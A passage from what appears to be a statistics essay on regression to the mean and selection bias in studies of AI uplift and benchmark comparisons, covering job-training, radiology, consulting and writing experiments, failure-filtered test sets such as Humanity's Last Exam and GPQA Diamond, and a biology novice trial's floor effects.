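5. Repeat with a new random division, for instance 100 times, and average the results.

#### Job training

Abadie and colleagues tried these methods on the National JTPA Study, a large American trial of job training from the late 1980s. Their sample has 1,681 men who were offered training and 849 who were not, and the outcome is earnings over the next 30 months. Over the whole sample, the offer raised earnings by $1,516.

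Under the ordinary procedure, the estimated effect was a statistically significant $2,380 among men with low predicted earnings. The estimates for the middle and high groups were not significant. A policymaker would conclude that training works best for the men who need it most.

With both corrected methods, the large effect was in the high group instead. It was $3,647 with leave-one-out and $3,569 with repeated splits, both significant, while the effects in the low and middle groups were small and not significant. Abadie and colleagues checked this by sorting the men by their earnings in the year before the trial, which needs no fitted model. The large effect was again among the higher earners.

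They then ran simulations modelled on the same data, in which training had no effect on anyone. The ordinary procedure still produced an estimated gain of more than $1,000 in the low group and an estimated loss of more than $1,000 in the high group. The regression had about 21 coefficients, for eight personal characteristics and 13 sites, so a man's own earnings carried only about 2.5% of the weight in his prediction. That was enough to bias the estimates because earnings varied so much among men with the same characteristics.

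#### Class size

The correction made less difference in Tennessee's Project STAR, which randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. Among 3,764 children who joined in kindergarten, small classes raised maths scores by 0.17 standard deviations on average. The ordinary procedure gave an effect about twice as large for children with low and middle predicted scores. For children with high predicted scores it gave a significant negative effect, which would mean that small classes harmed them.

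With either corrected method, the harm to the best pupils disappeared, leaving a small estimate that was not significant, but the low and middle groups still showed large, significant benefits. So an upward bias in the low group's estimate doesn't mean that the group gained nothing. The low group's apparent advantage was an artefact in the job-training data, but most of it seems to have been real in the class-size data, and only reanalysing the data revealed the difference.

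#### Choosing between the methods

Repeated splitting did best in the simulations. A single split also removes the bias, but it leaves out half the control group when measuring the effect, and the estimate depends on how the group is split. In some of the simulations, a single split had a larger typical error than the biased procedure it was meant to replace. Averaging over many splits recovers most of the lost precision.

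Leave-one-out is nearly as good, except when the characteristics can take only a few combinations. If Abadie and colleagues drop the school from the class-size model, the remaining characteristics are race, sex and eligibility for free lunches, which give only eight possible predictions. Many children then have predictions exactly on the boundary between two groups. Leaving out a low-scoring child slightly raises that child's prediction and moves the child up a group, while high-scoring children on the boundary stay where they are. A child's own score therefore affects the grouping again, which leave-one-out was meant to prevent. With so few predictors, the ordinary procedure barely overfits, so it is the better choice.

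### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

When each person works both with and without AI, the analyst has a control score for everyone and can sort people by skill without a regression. The analyst may then be tempted to use that score both to group people and to calculate how much AI helped them. Yu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this double use with data on 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding in chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists rated how likely each finding was on a scale from 0 to 100, and their error was the distance between that rating and a reference probability. The benefit of AI was the error without AI minus the error with it.

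When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unassisted error and their benefit from AI on the same cases, each extra point of unassisted error seemed to bring an extra 0.357 points of benefit, a highly significant slope. When they measured the two on separate sets of cases, the slope was still positive but no longer significant. Nor was it significant for any of the 15 findings separately, after correcting for the 15 tests. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict the overall benefit either.

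The first slope comes partly from regression to the mean, which splitting the cases removes. But splitting also leaves fewer cases to measure each radiologist's skill, which makes that measure noisier. Noise flattens the slope, so Yu and colleagues scaled both slopes up to compensate. The split result means that the strong evidence that skill makes a difference came from using the same cases twice, but it doesn't prove that skill makes no difference.

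In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) used the same collection of data but included more radiologists, 227 in all, and a second trait, calibration. People are well calibrated when their average confidence is close to their actual accuracy. Caplin and colleagues had earlier studied both ability and calibration in an experiment where online participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21. They measured the two traits on one set of photographs and the benefit from AI on another. Participants with lower ability gained more from AI, and among participants of the same ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. Someone who is right 70% of the time but 90% confident has a calibration gap of 20 points, and may overrule the AI when they should listen to it.

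The radiologists had read too few cases for that, so Martin used a leave-one-out method. For each patient, he computed the radiologist's unassisted accuracy and calibration from all the other patients, and related these to the improvement on that patient. This gave 8,500 radiologist-patient pairs. AI raised accuracy from 90.09% to 90.61%.

| Traits in the model | Change in AI benefit per standard deviation of accuracy | Change in AI benefit per standard deviation of calibration |
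|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 points (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 points (p = 0.960) |
| Both | −0.685 points (p = 0.005) | +0.493 points (p = 0.026) |

The accuracy coefficient doubles when Martin holds calibration fixed, because the two traits are correlated, at about 0.7 as the coefficients imply. A less accurate radiologist has more mistakes for the AI to correct but also tends to be a worse judge of when to trust it. These two tendencies partly offset each other, so the full effect of each shows only when the other is held constant.

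The two studies are compatible. Yu and colleagues found no dependable link between skill alone and benefit, and Martin's estimate for accuracy alone (−0.339) is small and just short of significance. Martin also found that among radiologists who are about equally well calibrated, the less accurate ones gain more (−0.685). That finding is interesting as an account of how people use advice. But for a hospital asking whether AI helps its weaker radiologists most, the relevant estimate is −0.339, because it compares radiologists without adjusting for their calibration.

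There are also reasons to be cautious about the conditional result. Martin did not preregister the analysis and coauthored the paper by Caplin and colleagues that it supports. In a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the earlier study, the accuracy coefficient with calibration held fixed was −0.431 and not significant (p = 0.195). The calibration result also lost significance under two other definitions of calibration, although the accuracy result did not. The calibration score is partly computed from accuracy, so the two share measurement error.

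Splitting by case also doesn't remove errors that last a whole session. If a radiologist was tired throughout the session without AI, the tiredness affects both the cases used for sorting and the cases used for measuring. Only a pretest on another day would prevent this overlap.

### Do weaker users gain most from AI?

Regression to the mean can make AI appear to help the least skilled people most even when it doesn't. Many studies report this pattern, and some commentators have concluded from it that AI is an equaliser. Whether the studies support that conclusion depends heavily on how each one sorted people by skill.

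#### Consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 385 first spent 30 minutes developing an idea for a new drink without AI. They then spent 90 minutes developing and marketing a new shoe, some with GPT-4 and some without. Among those who used GPT-4, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the drink task improved by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%.

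These percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, which is the unsafe use of a pretest. The abstract describes them this way, and the matching chart in the published version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) shows only consultants who used AI, with their drink scores beside their shoe scores. After regrading, the gains in the published version are 31% and 11%, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

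The experiment also had a control group of 130 consultants who did both tasks without AI. Comparison with this group leaves little doubt that AI helped on average: on a ten-point scale, shoe plans averaged 4.38 without AI and 5.77 with it. But the article does not report how each half of the control group changed between tasks, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about skill. A reader of One Useful Thing, the newsletter of study co-author Ethan Mollick, suggested splitting the control group in the same way to see whether its bottom half "improves" too.

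One published figure suggests that the check would matter. In a regression covering all 385 consultants, a one-point lead over another consultant on the drink task predicted a lead of only 0.174 points on the shoe task, if both used AI or neither did. The drink score was a weak guide to the shoe score, so most of the gap between the halves would have disappeared anyway.

The table below shows how large this effect could be. The drink scores are invented, but the average shoe scores and the slope of 0.174 are the published ones. The AI adds the same 1.39 points to everyone's score.

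| | Bottom half | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| Drink task, no AI (invented) | 4.34 | 5.27 |
| Shoe task, no AI | 4.29 | 4.46 |
| Shoe task, with AI | 5.69 | 5.85 |
| Change from own drink score, no AI | −1% | −15% |
| Change from own drink score, with AI | +31% | +11% |
| Lift over the control group | +1.39 points | +1.39 points |

An AI that helped both halves equally could therefore have produced the published 31% and 11%, but this doesn't show that it did, because the slope of 0.174 pools people who used AI with people who didn't. If the slope were about 0.4 in the control group and 0.06 among AI users, the overall figure would be about the same, and AI really would have removed most of the difference in skill. Both possibilities fit the published percentages, but the control group's data could show which is right.

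Noy and Zhang (2023) made the missing comparison in an experiment on professional writing tasks. Everyone did a first task without AI, and some people had ChatGPT for a second. The slope relating second scores to first scores was flatter for the people who had ChatGPT than for those who did not. Noise in the first score flattens both slopes by the same proportion, so it can't explain the difference. A ceiling on the grades might explain it, if the best writers had no room to score higher. Still, this is much better evidence that AI narrowed a gap than any before-and-after gain.

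#### Children telling stories

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, had primary-school children tell one story with a paper storyboard and another with an AI system that suggested keywords and drew pictures. Five experts rated the stories from 1 to 5. Among the 38 children who completed both, the gap in quality between stronger and weaker storytellers was 83.5% smaller with AI.

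Fan and colleagues classed children as stronger or weaker by the rating of their paper story. They also subtracted this rating from the AI story's rating to get each child's gain, so the same rating affects both the child's group and the child's gain. The bottom third gained 0.81 points and the top third lost 0.29.

Fan and colleagues recognised the danger and ran several checks. In one, they calculated the baseline from some of the raters and the gain from the others, in all ten possible combinations. The correlation between baseline and gain weakened only a little, from −0.73 to a median of −0.63, which rules out the raters' quirks as the main cause. But all the raters read the same paper story, so if a child had a poor idea that day, it still lowered the baseline and raised the gain. In another check, they predicted the AI rating from the paper rating and found a slope of 0.24, far below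 1, which they took as a sign that AI had compressed the differences. But two paper stories by the same child would also give a slope below 1, and without knowing that slope, we can't tell whether AI compressed the differences.

Suppose two paper stories by the same child would correlate at 0.5, which seems plausible for a single short story. Half of the gap would then close on a second paper story. AI left 16.5% of the original gap, about a third of the half that would have remained, so it would have closed about two-thirds of the lasting difference, which would still be a large effect. If the correlation were as low as 0.17, AI would have closed none of that difference.

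Better evidence comes from the children's ratings of their own creative writing, which Fan and colleagues treat as a secondary measure. The children rated themselves before the experiment, so the ratings don't depend on how well one story turned out. Those who rated themselves lower gained more from AI, with a correlation of −0.34 (p = 0.036). Self-ratings are a crude measure of skill, though, and 38 children is a small sample. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that only an independent pretest could settle the question.

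#### Education

The cleanest evidence that AI narrows gaps comes from a study that grouped people by education instead of by a score. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave a random subset of 1,174 adults an AI assistant for a business problem. Without AI, more educated participants outperformed less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller, so less educated participants gained about 0.41 standard deviations more from the assistant.

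Luck on the business problem did not affect who counted as less educated, and each of the two gaps was measured in its own randomly assigned group, so regression to the mean cannot explain the result. However, the result applies only to performance while using AI. The education gap was still there when participants did a follow-up exercise without it.

#### When stronger users gain more

Some studies find that AI helps high performers more than low performers. Otis and colleagues gave AI-generated business advice to small-business owners in Kenya and found no effect on average, but the high performers benefited and the low performers did worse. Regression to the mean can't produce this pattern, and would tend to hide it in studies that compare people with their own earlier results.

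The opposite result deserves more suspicion. Choi and Schwarcz found that AI greatly helped the weakest law students on exam questions, while the strongest did worse with it. Chance alone would also produce gains for the weakest and losses for the strongest if the students' earlier marks served as the comparison, so the finding needs a control group sorted by the same marks. The effect may well be real, since a mediocre draft can mislead a good student.

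The work on calibration could also plausibly explain the Kenyan result. Running a business is an open-ended task, and an entrepreneur has to decide which of the AI's suggestions to follow. If the weaker entrepreneurs were also worse at telling good advice from bad, having more to learn would not have been enough to help them.

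## Comparing models on questions chosen because someone failed them

A new model nearly always scores higher than an old one on the questions the old one failed, even if it is no better overall. This is partly due to chance, since the old model would get some of those questions right on another try. It also happens because different models fail different questions, so a question the old model always fails may be easy for a new model of the same overall ability. Running the old model again on those questions removes the effect of chance but not the effect of these differences.

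### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B take a 100-question test, and each model gives the same answers every time it takes the test. Each gets 60 questions right, including 45 that both get right.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A wrong | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Models A and B are equally good, but on the 40 questions that A fails, B gets 15 right (37.5%) and A gets none. A fresh control run doesn't change this, because A fails all 40 again. If an evaluator starts from the 40 questions that B fails, A scores 37.5% and B scores zero. Both comparisons are accurate and repeatable.

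The questions A fails are harder than average for B too. B scores 75% on the questions A gets right, twice its score on the ones A gets wrong. But the questions A fails are much harder for A than for B, and an evaluator who sorts questions by A's score can't separate this model-specific difficulty from the difficulty that both models face.

The 37.5% is useful to a company that can tell when A has failed and pass the question to B. With both models, it would solve 75 questions instead of 60. But it would also solve 75 if it started with B and used A as the backup.

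Real comparisons usually involve chance as well. In the next example, A still averages 60%, but its answers vary from run to run, and B is slightly better, at 65%.

| | A, first run | A, fresh run | B | B minus A's fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions A first got wrong | 0% | 15% | 45% | +30 points |
| 60 questions A first got right | 100% | 90% | 78.3% | −11.7 points |
| All 100 questions | 60% | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

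The first run makes B look 45 points better on the hard subset. The fresh run cuts that lead to 30 points, because the other 15 were luck. B leads by only 5 points on the whole test.

The formula for regression to the mean extends to this case. Let x be A's first score on a question, m_A and m_B the two models' average scores, and r the reliability of A's scores. Let b be the slope of the line that best predicts B's score from A's first score, which is the covariance of the two models' scores divided by the variance of A's. On questions where A first scored x, A's fresh score will average m_A + r(x − m_A), and B's will average m_B + b(x − m_A). B's lift over the fresh run is the difference between them:

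(m_B − m_A) + (r − b)(m_A − x)

The first part is the overall lift. In the first example, r is 1 and b is 0.375, so the second part is the whole 37.5 points. In the second example, r is 0.75 and b is 0.333, so the second part is 0.417 × 60, or 25 points.

The second part can be positive merely because the models find different questions hard, or because B has improved most on questions that are hard for every model. Evaluators usually want to know whether B has improved in this way, but distinguishing the two explanations requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from A.

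OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, which may exaggerate Astra's improvement over those models. If Astra and the older model both answer every conversation afresh, the older model's bad luck in its original answers no longer counts against it. But the conversations still come from areas where earlier models were weak, and users could not yet have flagged Astra's mistakes.

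### Running the old model again

A fresh control run is still worth doing, because luck often accounts for much of the apparent lift and this is the simplest way to remove it. The evaluator fixes the hard subset, runs the new model and reruns the old one on it, and excludes the answers used to select the questions from the comparison. In the earlier example of 200 questions with five answers each, five fresh answers to each of the 64 questions that scored zero would add 320 answers to the original 1,000.

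The fresh run has to use the same set-up as the first. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. The model's average scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores from repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. A model that scores 77% on this test fails about 45 questions, so four or five extra right answers would raise its score on that subset by 10 points. This sensitivity is one reason to collect several fresh answers per question. Epoch AI reports that evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results.

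Set-up matters more when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, switching the scaffold (the software that runs the agent and supplies its tools) changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. If the old model's fresh run used a better scaffold than its first run, the evaluator would mistake part of the scaffold's effect for luck.

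Some failures have nothing to do with the model's ability. Epoch AI found that companies hosting open models sometimes returned error messages, empty replies or cut-off replies, and in that experiment it scored the errors as wrong answers. If the fault is temporary, a fresh control run corrects for it. A permanent fault, such as a limit on reply length that is too low for the test, will affect the fresh run too. A new model on a different host would then show a large lift on questions that the old model might have been able to answer. An evaluator can catch many of these cases by reading the failed replies before finalizing the hard subset.

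A fresh run also requires the old model to be available. If its developer has withdrawn it, the evaluator can use split sampling instead, as long as the original run collected more than one answer per question.

### When luck is almost absent

Cacioli compared two pairs of small open-weight model versions on questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Scores based on ten answers were almost perfectly reliable, so the comparison shows how much scores on individual questions can change when luck plays little part. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

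To decide which questions had really changed, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's improvement exceeds measurement error. For each question, the index is

(new score − old score) / S

Here S is the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors of measurement. Each model's standard error of measurement is s√(1 − r), where s is the standard deviation of its question scores and r is their reliability. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. For the Llama pair, the two standard errors of measurement are 0.058 and 0.062, so S is 0.085 and a question's score has to move by 16.7 points. For the Qwen pair it has to move by 10.7 points. Each question has ten answers, so both thresholds require a change of at least two answers.

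Using one threshold for every question is crude because luck affects some questions more than others. If two identical models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of ten will differ by two or more about half the time. If the chance is 2%, this happens only about 3% of the time. The index therefore counts too many chance differences as changes on questions of middling difficulty, but far fewer when the chance of a correct answer is near zero, as it is in hard subsets. Cacioli acknowledges the uneven noise and suggests that a beta-binomial model would handle it better.

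Even so, the index is better than comparing one answer from each version, as most evaluators do. Cacioli tried the single-answer comparison on the Llama pair, with the randomness in the models' answers turned off. The answer switched between right and wrong on 329 questions, but 83 of those showed no reliable change over ten answers. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

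#### Regression toward the middle

Of the questions whose scores reliably changed, all those that started low improved and most of those that started high got worse. Cacioli gives two different totals for changed questions in the Llama pair, 426 and 591, so the Qwen pair is safer to examine. Of the 273 analyzed questions on which Qwen 2.5 scored 20% or less, 226 reliably improved and none got worse. Cacioli attributes the direction of these changes to regression toward the middle, since scores near the floor can only go up and scores near the ceiling can only go down.

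If that means regression to the mean, it can't account for much, as with the Llama pair. A question on which Qwen 2.5 scored zero should gain only about half a point on a rerun, but the median change among all the Qwen questions that reliably changed was 90 points.

A score at the floor doesn't have to rise, since it can also stay there. Most did, but the analysis left out every question that both versions always failed. Qwen 2.5 failed 953 of the 2,000 questions on all ten tries. At most 273 of them can be in the low-scoring group, so the analysis excluded at least 680. If those 680 stayed at zero, counting them lowers the share of low-scoring questions that improved from 83% to less than 24%.

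The threshold also made it hard for a low-scoring question to count as worse. A question that starts at zero or 10% can't lose two right answers out of ten, so a low-scoring question could show a reliable decline only if it started at 20%. The threshold also prevents a question that starts at 90% or 100% from showing a reliable improvement.

The changes are mostly real. Across the whole Qwen comparison, accuracy improved on 306 questions and fell on 254. These changes nearly cancelled, so average accuracy rose only modestly. This resembles the example of models A and B, in which each solves questions that the other can't. Cacioli's other results also suggest that different questions are hard for different models. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the rest. Cacioli points out that regression to the mean does not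 depend on subject. The questions that changed were also largely different for the two pairs, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the changes on the 431 questions that both analyses kept.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, report results for hard problems, including the ones that never improve. They trained three small models three times each on maths problems by rewarding correct answers, and called a problem hard if the model solved it less than 10% of the time at the start. Depending on the model, between 14% and 32% of the hard problems improved in all three runs. Between 17% and 30% stayed below 10% in all three, although the model had sometimes solved them during training. For another 24% to 47%, the model produced no correct answer at all in at least one run. An analysis of only the problems that improved would have made the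 training look far more effective.

### Test sets built from models' failures

Some benchmarks consist of questions that models failed. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed or, on a multiple-choice question, did worse than guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test, and expert reviewers chose the final set from those.

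Models released before the benchmark then scored between 2.7% and 8.5% on it. The scores are so low because of the filter, but luck keeps them above zero. A model that solves a question one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing it on a single try, so many such questions pass the filter and the model later solves a few of them. The Consortium warns that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. A model that wasn't used in the filtering could also score a few points higher just because it tends to fail different questions.

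Later gains are too large to dismiss this way. GPT-5 scored 25.3%. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from 1 May 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 44.3%. Comparing those two models with each other is fairer than comparing either with a model from the time of the filter, because both came out long after the questions were chosen.

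#### The penalty for helping to choose

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, used seven models to shorten existing tests. They dropped nine-tenths of the questions that all seven answered correctly with high confidence. They also dropped questions that the models could answer without seeing the question text, and thinned out near-duplicates. This cut ARC, a set of school science questions, from 3,530 to 1,097.

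The ranking of 29 models hardly changed. But at least six of the seven selecting models were also in the ranking, and their published scores suggest they were penalized. Removing the easy questions removes only right answers for a selecting model, because a question counts as easy only if all seven selecting models got it right. Other models may also lose some wrong answers, which helps their scores. Accuracies on the full and shortened versions of ARC imply that the six selecting models kept 85% to 88% of their wrong answers, while five other models kept 56% to 84%.

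Much of that spread arises because weaker models get more easy questions wrong. Llama 3 70B was not on the panel but was about as strong as its best model. The shorter test kept 84% of the questions it got wrong, so it gained very little. Llama 3 8B gained more. On the full test it was 1.9 points behind Yi-34B, one of the selecting models. If every wrong answer had stayed in, the gap would have grown to about 6 points on the shorter test, but it shrank to 0.3.

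Gupta and colleagues' rule is mild because it keeps a question if any of the seven models misses it. Adversarially built test sets often keep the questions that a single model fails. Phang and colleagues (2021) found that such sets penalise the model used to build them.

#### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to select easy questions. Its benchmark has 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each built from one seed question. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tried candidate seeds four times each on five models, two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept only the seeds that a model got wrong at least once.

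A question that all five models get right 97% of the time has a 46% chance of producing at least one mistake in 20 tries, which is enough to pass this filter. Some seeds are therefore in the benchmark because of a single unlucky answer, and the models that gave those answers should do better on those seeds next time. The filter applied only to the seeds, so the luck that let a seed in shouldn't carry over to the other questions in its family.

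On the main score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers consistently well over repeated tries and all the variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this stricter score. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

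None of those three models was on the panel used to choose the seeds, so the selection doesn't directly handicap any of them. It could do so indirectly if new models inherit weaknesses from older models by the same company. OpenAI had only one model on the panel, while Google and Anthropic had two each, so OpenAI's newer models might have a slight advantage. Rebuilding the benchmark with a different panel would show whether this matters. The filter is a bigger problem for comparisons across generations. GPT-5.5 was on the panel, so any lead GPT-6.2 Astra has over it on these questions probably overstates the improvement.

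### Hard sets chosen by people

GPQA Diamond avoids these problems because its questions were selected using people's answers, so the selection handicaps neither model in a comparison. It is part of GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the 198 Diamond questions are those that two independent experts both answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried them got wrong.

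Human scores on Diamond exaggerate how much expertise helps if they reuse the answers that selected the questions. By definition, the experts who gave those answers would score 100%, and the non-experts would score below 50%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but those figures are for the full set of 448 questions, so they are not a baseline for Diamond either.

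New experts would probably score somewhere between 65% and 100% on Diamond. Suppose experts' chances of success on questions in the full set follow a Beta(2.6, 1.4) distribution, which has a mean of 65%. If two experts both get a question right, a third has on average a 4.6/6, or 77%, chance of getting it right. Keeping only questions that non-experts failed might lower this somewhat. Showing that a model outperforms experts on Diamond therefore requires testing a panel of experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

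GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, compared with 25% for random guessing. Scores have since risen so much that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the method behind a widely used index of model ability, now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test, along with the original Humanity's Last Exam. The index instead uses newer hard subsets, including HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, and 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a science test. Before comparing models on these subsets, it is worth checking whether any of the models helped select the questions.

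The same applies to HealthBench Hard, on which GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.5 points. The benchmark is older than both models, so neither could have influenced the choice of questions. But if the questions were chosen because earlier OpenAI models scored poorly on them, they may be harder for whichever of the two is more like those earlier models, which could account for some of the gap.

Another problem with choosing questions that everyone fails is that some may be faulty. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, all twelve models missed the same 107. At least one of these refers to a missing figure, and another has a garbled correct option. Gupta and colleagues also warn that removing easy questions raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. GPQA Diamond avoids many such faults by requiring two experts to agree, but a good question can still mislead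 strong models more than weak ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that on six of 165 Diamond questions, weaker models mostly guessed while stronger ones tended to choose the same wrong option.

### Choosing a method

For a claim about hard questions in general, the best approach is to use the questions that a third model fails. Suppose model C also gets 60 of the 100 questions right and shares 45 of those right answers with A and 45 with B. On the 40 questions that C fails, A and B both score 37.5%, so the comparison correctly shows no lift. This works only if C is about equally similar to A and B. If C is an earlier version of A and shares 55 right answers with it, A will score only 12.5% on C's failures while B still scores 37.5%, and B will seem 25 points better. Using a panel of models from several developers reduces this risk, but collecting their answers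 costs more, and questions that the whole panel fails are more likely to be faulty.

Human answers, or the time a skilled person needs for each question, measure difficulty independently of any model. The main drawback is the labour. GPQA's non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, so one attempt at all 448 questions takes over 224 hours. Difficulty for humans may also be a poor guide to what is hard for models, as Humanity's First Exam shows. If the two are only loosely related, a subset that is hard for people will contain many questions that are easy for both models, and the lift on it will be similar to the lift on the whole test.

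If both models have already taken the full test, reporting how each does on the other's failures requires no extra testing. In the example where A scores 60% and B 65%, B solves 18 of the 40 questions that A fails, and A solves 13 of the 35 that B fails, which gives B its lead of five questions. Quoting B's 45% on A's failures without A's 37% on B's failures would make that lead look much larger. The two counts also help show how certain the lead is, since a split at least this uneven would occur nearly half the time if the models were equally good. However, they measure overall improvement and don't show whether B gained more on hard questions than on easy ones.

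Leaving the selecting model out of the ranking is a simple solution for a leaderboard, but a study of lift needs the old model as its baseline. The evaluator can instead build a separate hard subset for each model from the other models' failures, so that no model's own answers affect which questions it gets. The models then answer slightly different sets of questions, which may account for some of the difference between their scores. If only the old and new models are available, the evaluator can still do a fresh control run and describe the result as lift on questions that the old model tends to fail.

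## Detecting floor and ceiling effects

Split sampling and fresh control runs remove the false lift that comes from luck, but they can't recover differences that the scale never recorded.

A floor can make lift look too small, because progress that falls short of the pass mark doesn't register. It can also make lift look too large if the evaluator selects cases that scored zero partly by bad luck, since their scores can only stay the same or rise on a rerun.

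### Guessing raises the floor

Guessing gives a four-option question a practical floor of 25%. It also shrinks the lift and makes it noisier. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, their expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. AI help that raises k from 0 to 8% raises the score from 25% to only 31%. On a 100-question test taken once in each condition, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its chance error) is about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 6-point lift. If people had to write their own answers and guesses never succeeded, the lift would be 8 points and its standard error only 2.7.

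If the average score on a subset of four-option questions is below 25%, the chance rate, it will usually rise on a retest. Suppose eight unaided people guess on each of 200 such questions. On about 73 of the questions, at most one of the eight will be right, and the average score on those questions will be about 9%. Eight new people who also guess will average 25% on them, a false lift of 16 points.

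Scores can also be below chance for a lasting reason, such as a tempting wrong option, and fresh control answers will then stay low. Even then, an evaluator should compare the treated score with chance (25%) as well as with the control score. If a wrong option misleads unaided people into scoring 10%, an AI whose advice is effectively random will raise their score by 15 points without teaching them anything.

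### A laboratory trial in which few people finished

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a careful trial whose main result was close to the floor. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work on biology tasks for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading LLMs. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

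| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With LLMs (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Second core task | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Third core task | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people completed all three tasks with LLMs, and five did without them. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with LLMs divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to LLMs multiplying it by about two and a half. Ratios of such small rates are unstable, and two more successes in the LLM group would have raised this one to 1.18.

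Requiring success on all three tasks gave most participants a score of zero. Someone who passed two tasks scored the same as someone who left in the first week. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions also counted as failures. This is right because it preserves the random assignment, but it means some zeros were not caused by the difficulty of the tasks.

#### The chance of detecting a doubling

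Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At those rates, the trial would have had 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of finding a significant effect.

The actual control rate was 6.6%. If LLMs doubled it to 13.2%, there would be about five successes in the control group and ten in the LLM group, on average. The trial used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, and its power to detect this doubling is only about 29%. A rougher calculation using the normal approximation gives 39%. The trial's own estimate is about 36%, but for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect.

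With five successes in the control group, the LLM group needed at least 13 for a significant result, more than two and a half times the control rate. Each group would need roughly 280 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The trial was also unlikely to detect harm, because its test was one-sided, for benefit only, and even a two-sided test would have found significant harm only if nobody in the LLM group had finished.

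Given the main result, the very large effect that the researchers had planned for is unlikely, but LLMs may still have helped with the full workflow.

#### Progress short of the pass mark

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how many people in each group reached each step. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of them, all except final completion of the second core task.

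This is weaker evidence than leads in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because the same people appear at every step and nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones. A lead at the start of a task therefore tends to carry through to the end. The result also depends on which steps are counted. On a preregistered milestone for the third core task, which is not one of the 22 steps, ten people succeeded in each group. The LLM group was ahead on the milestones for the other three tasks, but none of those differences was significant.

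An ordinal analysis makes better use of this information. It ranks people by the furthest step they reached, without assuming that moving from step one to step two represents as much progress as moving from four to five. For each task, Hong and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for getting further with LLMs than without. The probability that LLMs had a positive effect ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks, which leaves about a 19% chance at the lower end that they had no effect or a negative one.

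The model assumes the odds ratio is the same at every step of a task. That may be wrong here, because on the second core task the LLM group asked for materials sooner but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as the control group. If LLMs mainly help people get started, a single odds ratio will overstate their effect on finishing.

#### Which novices gained most?

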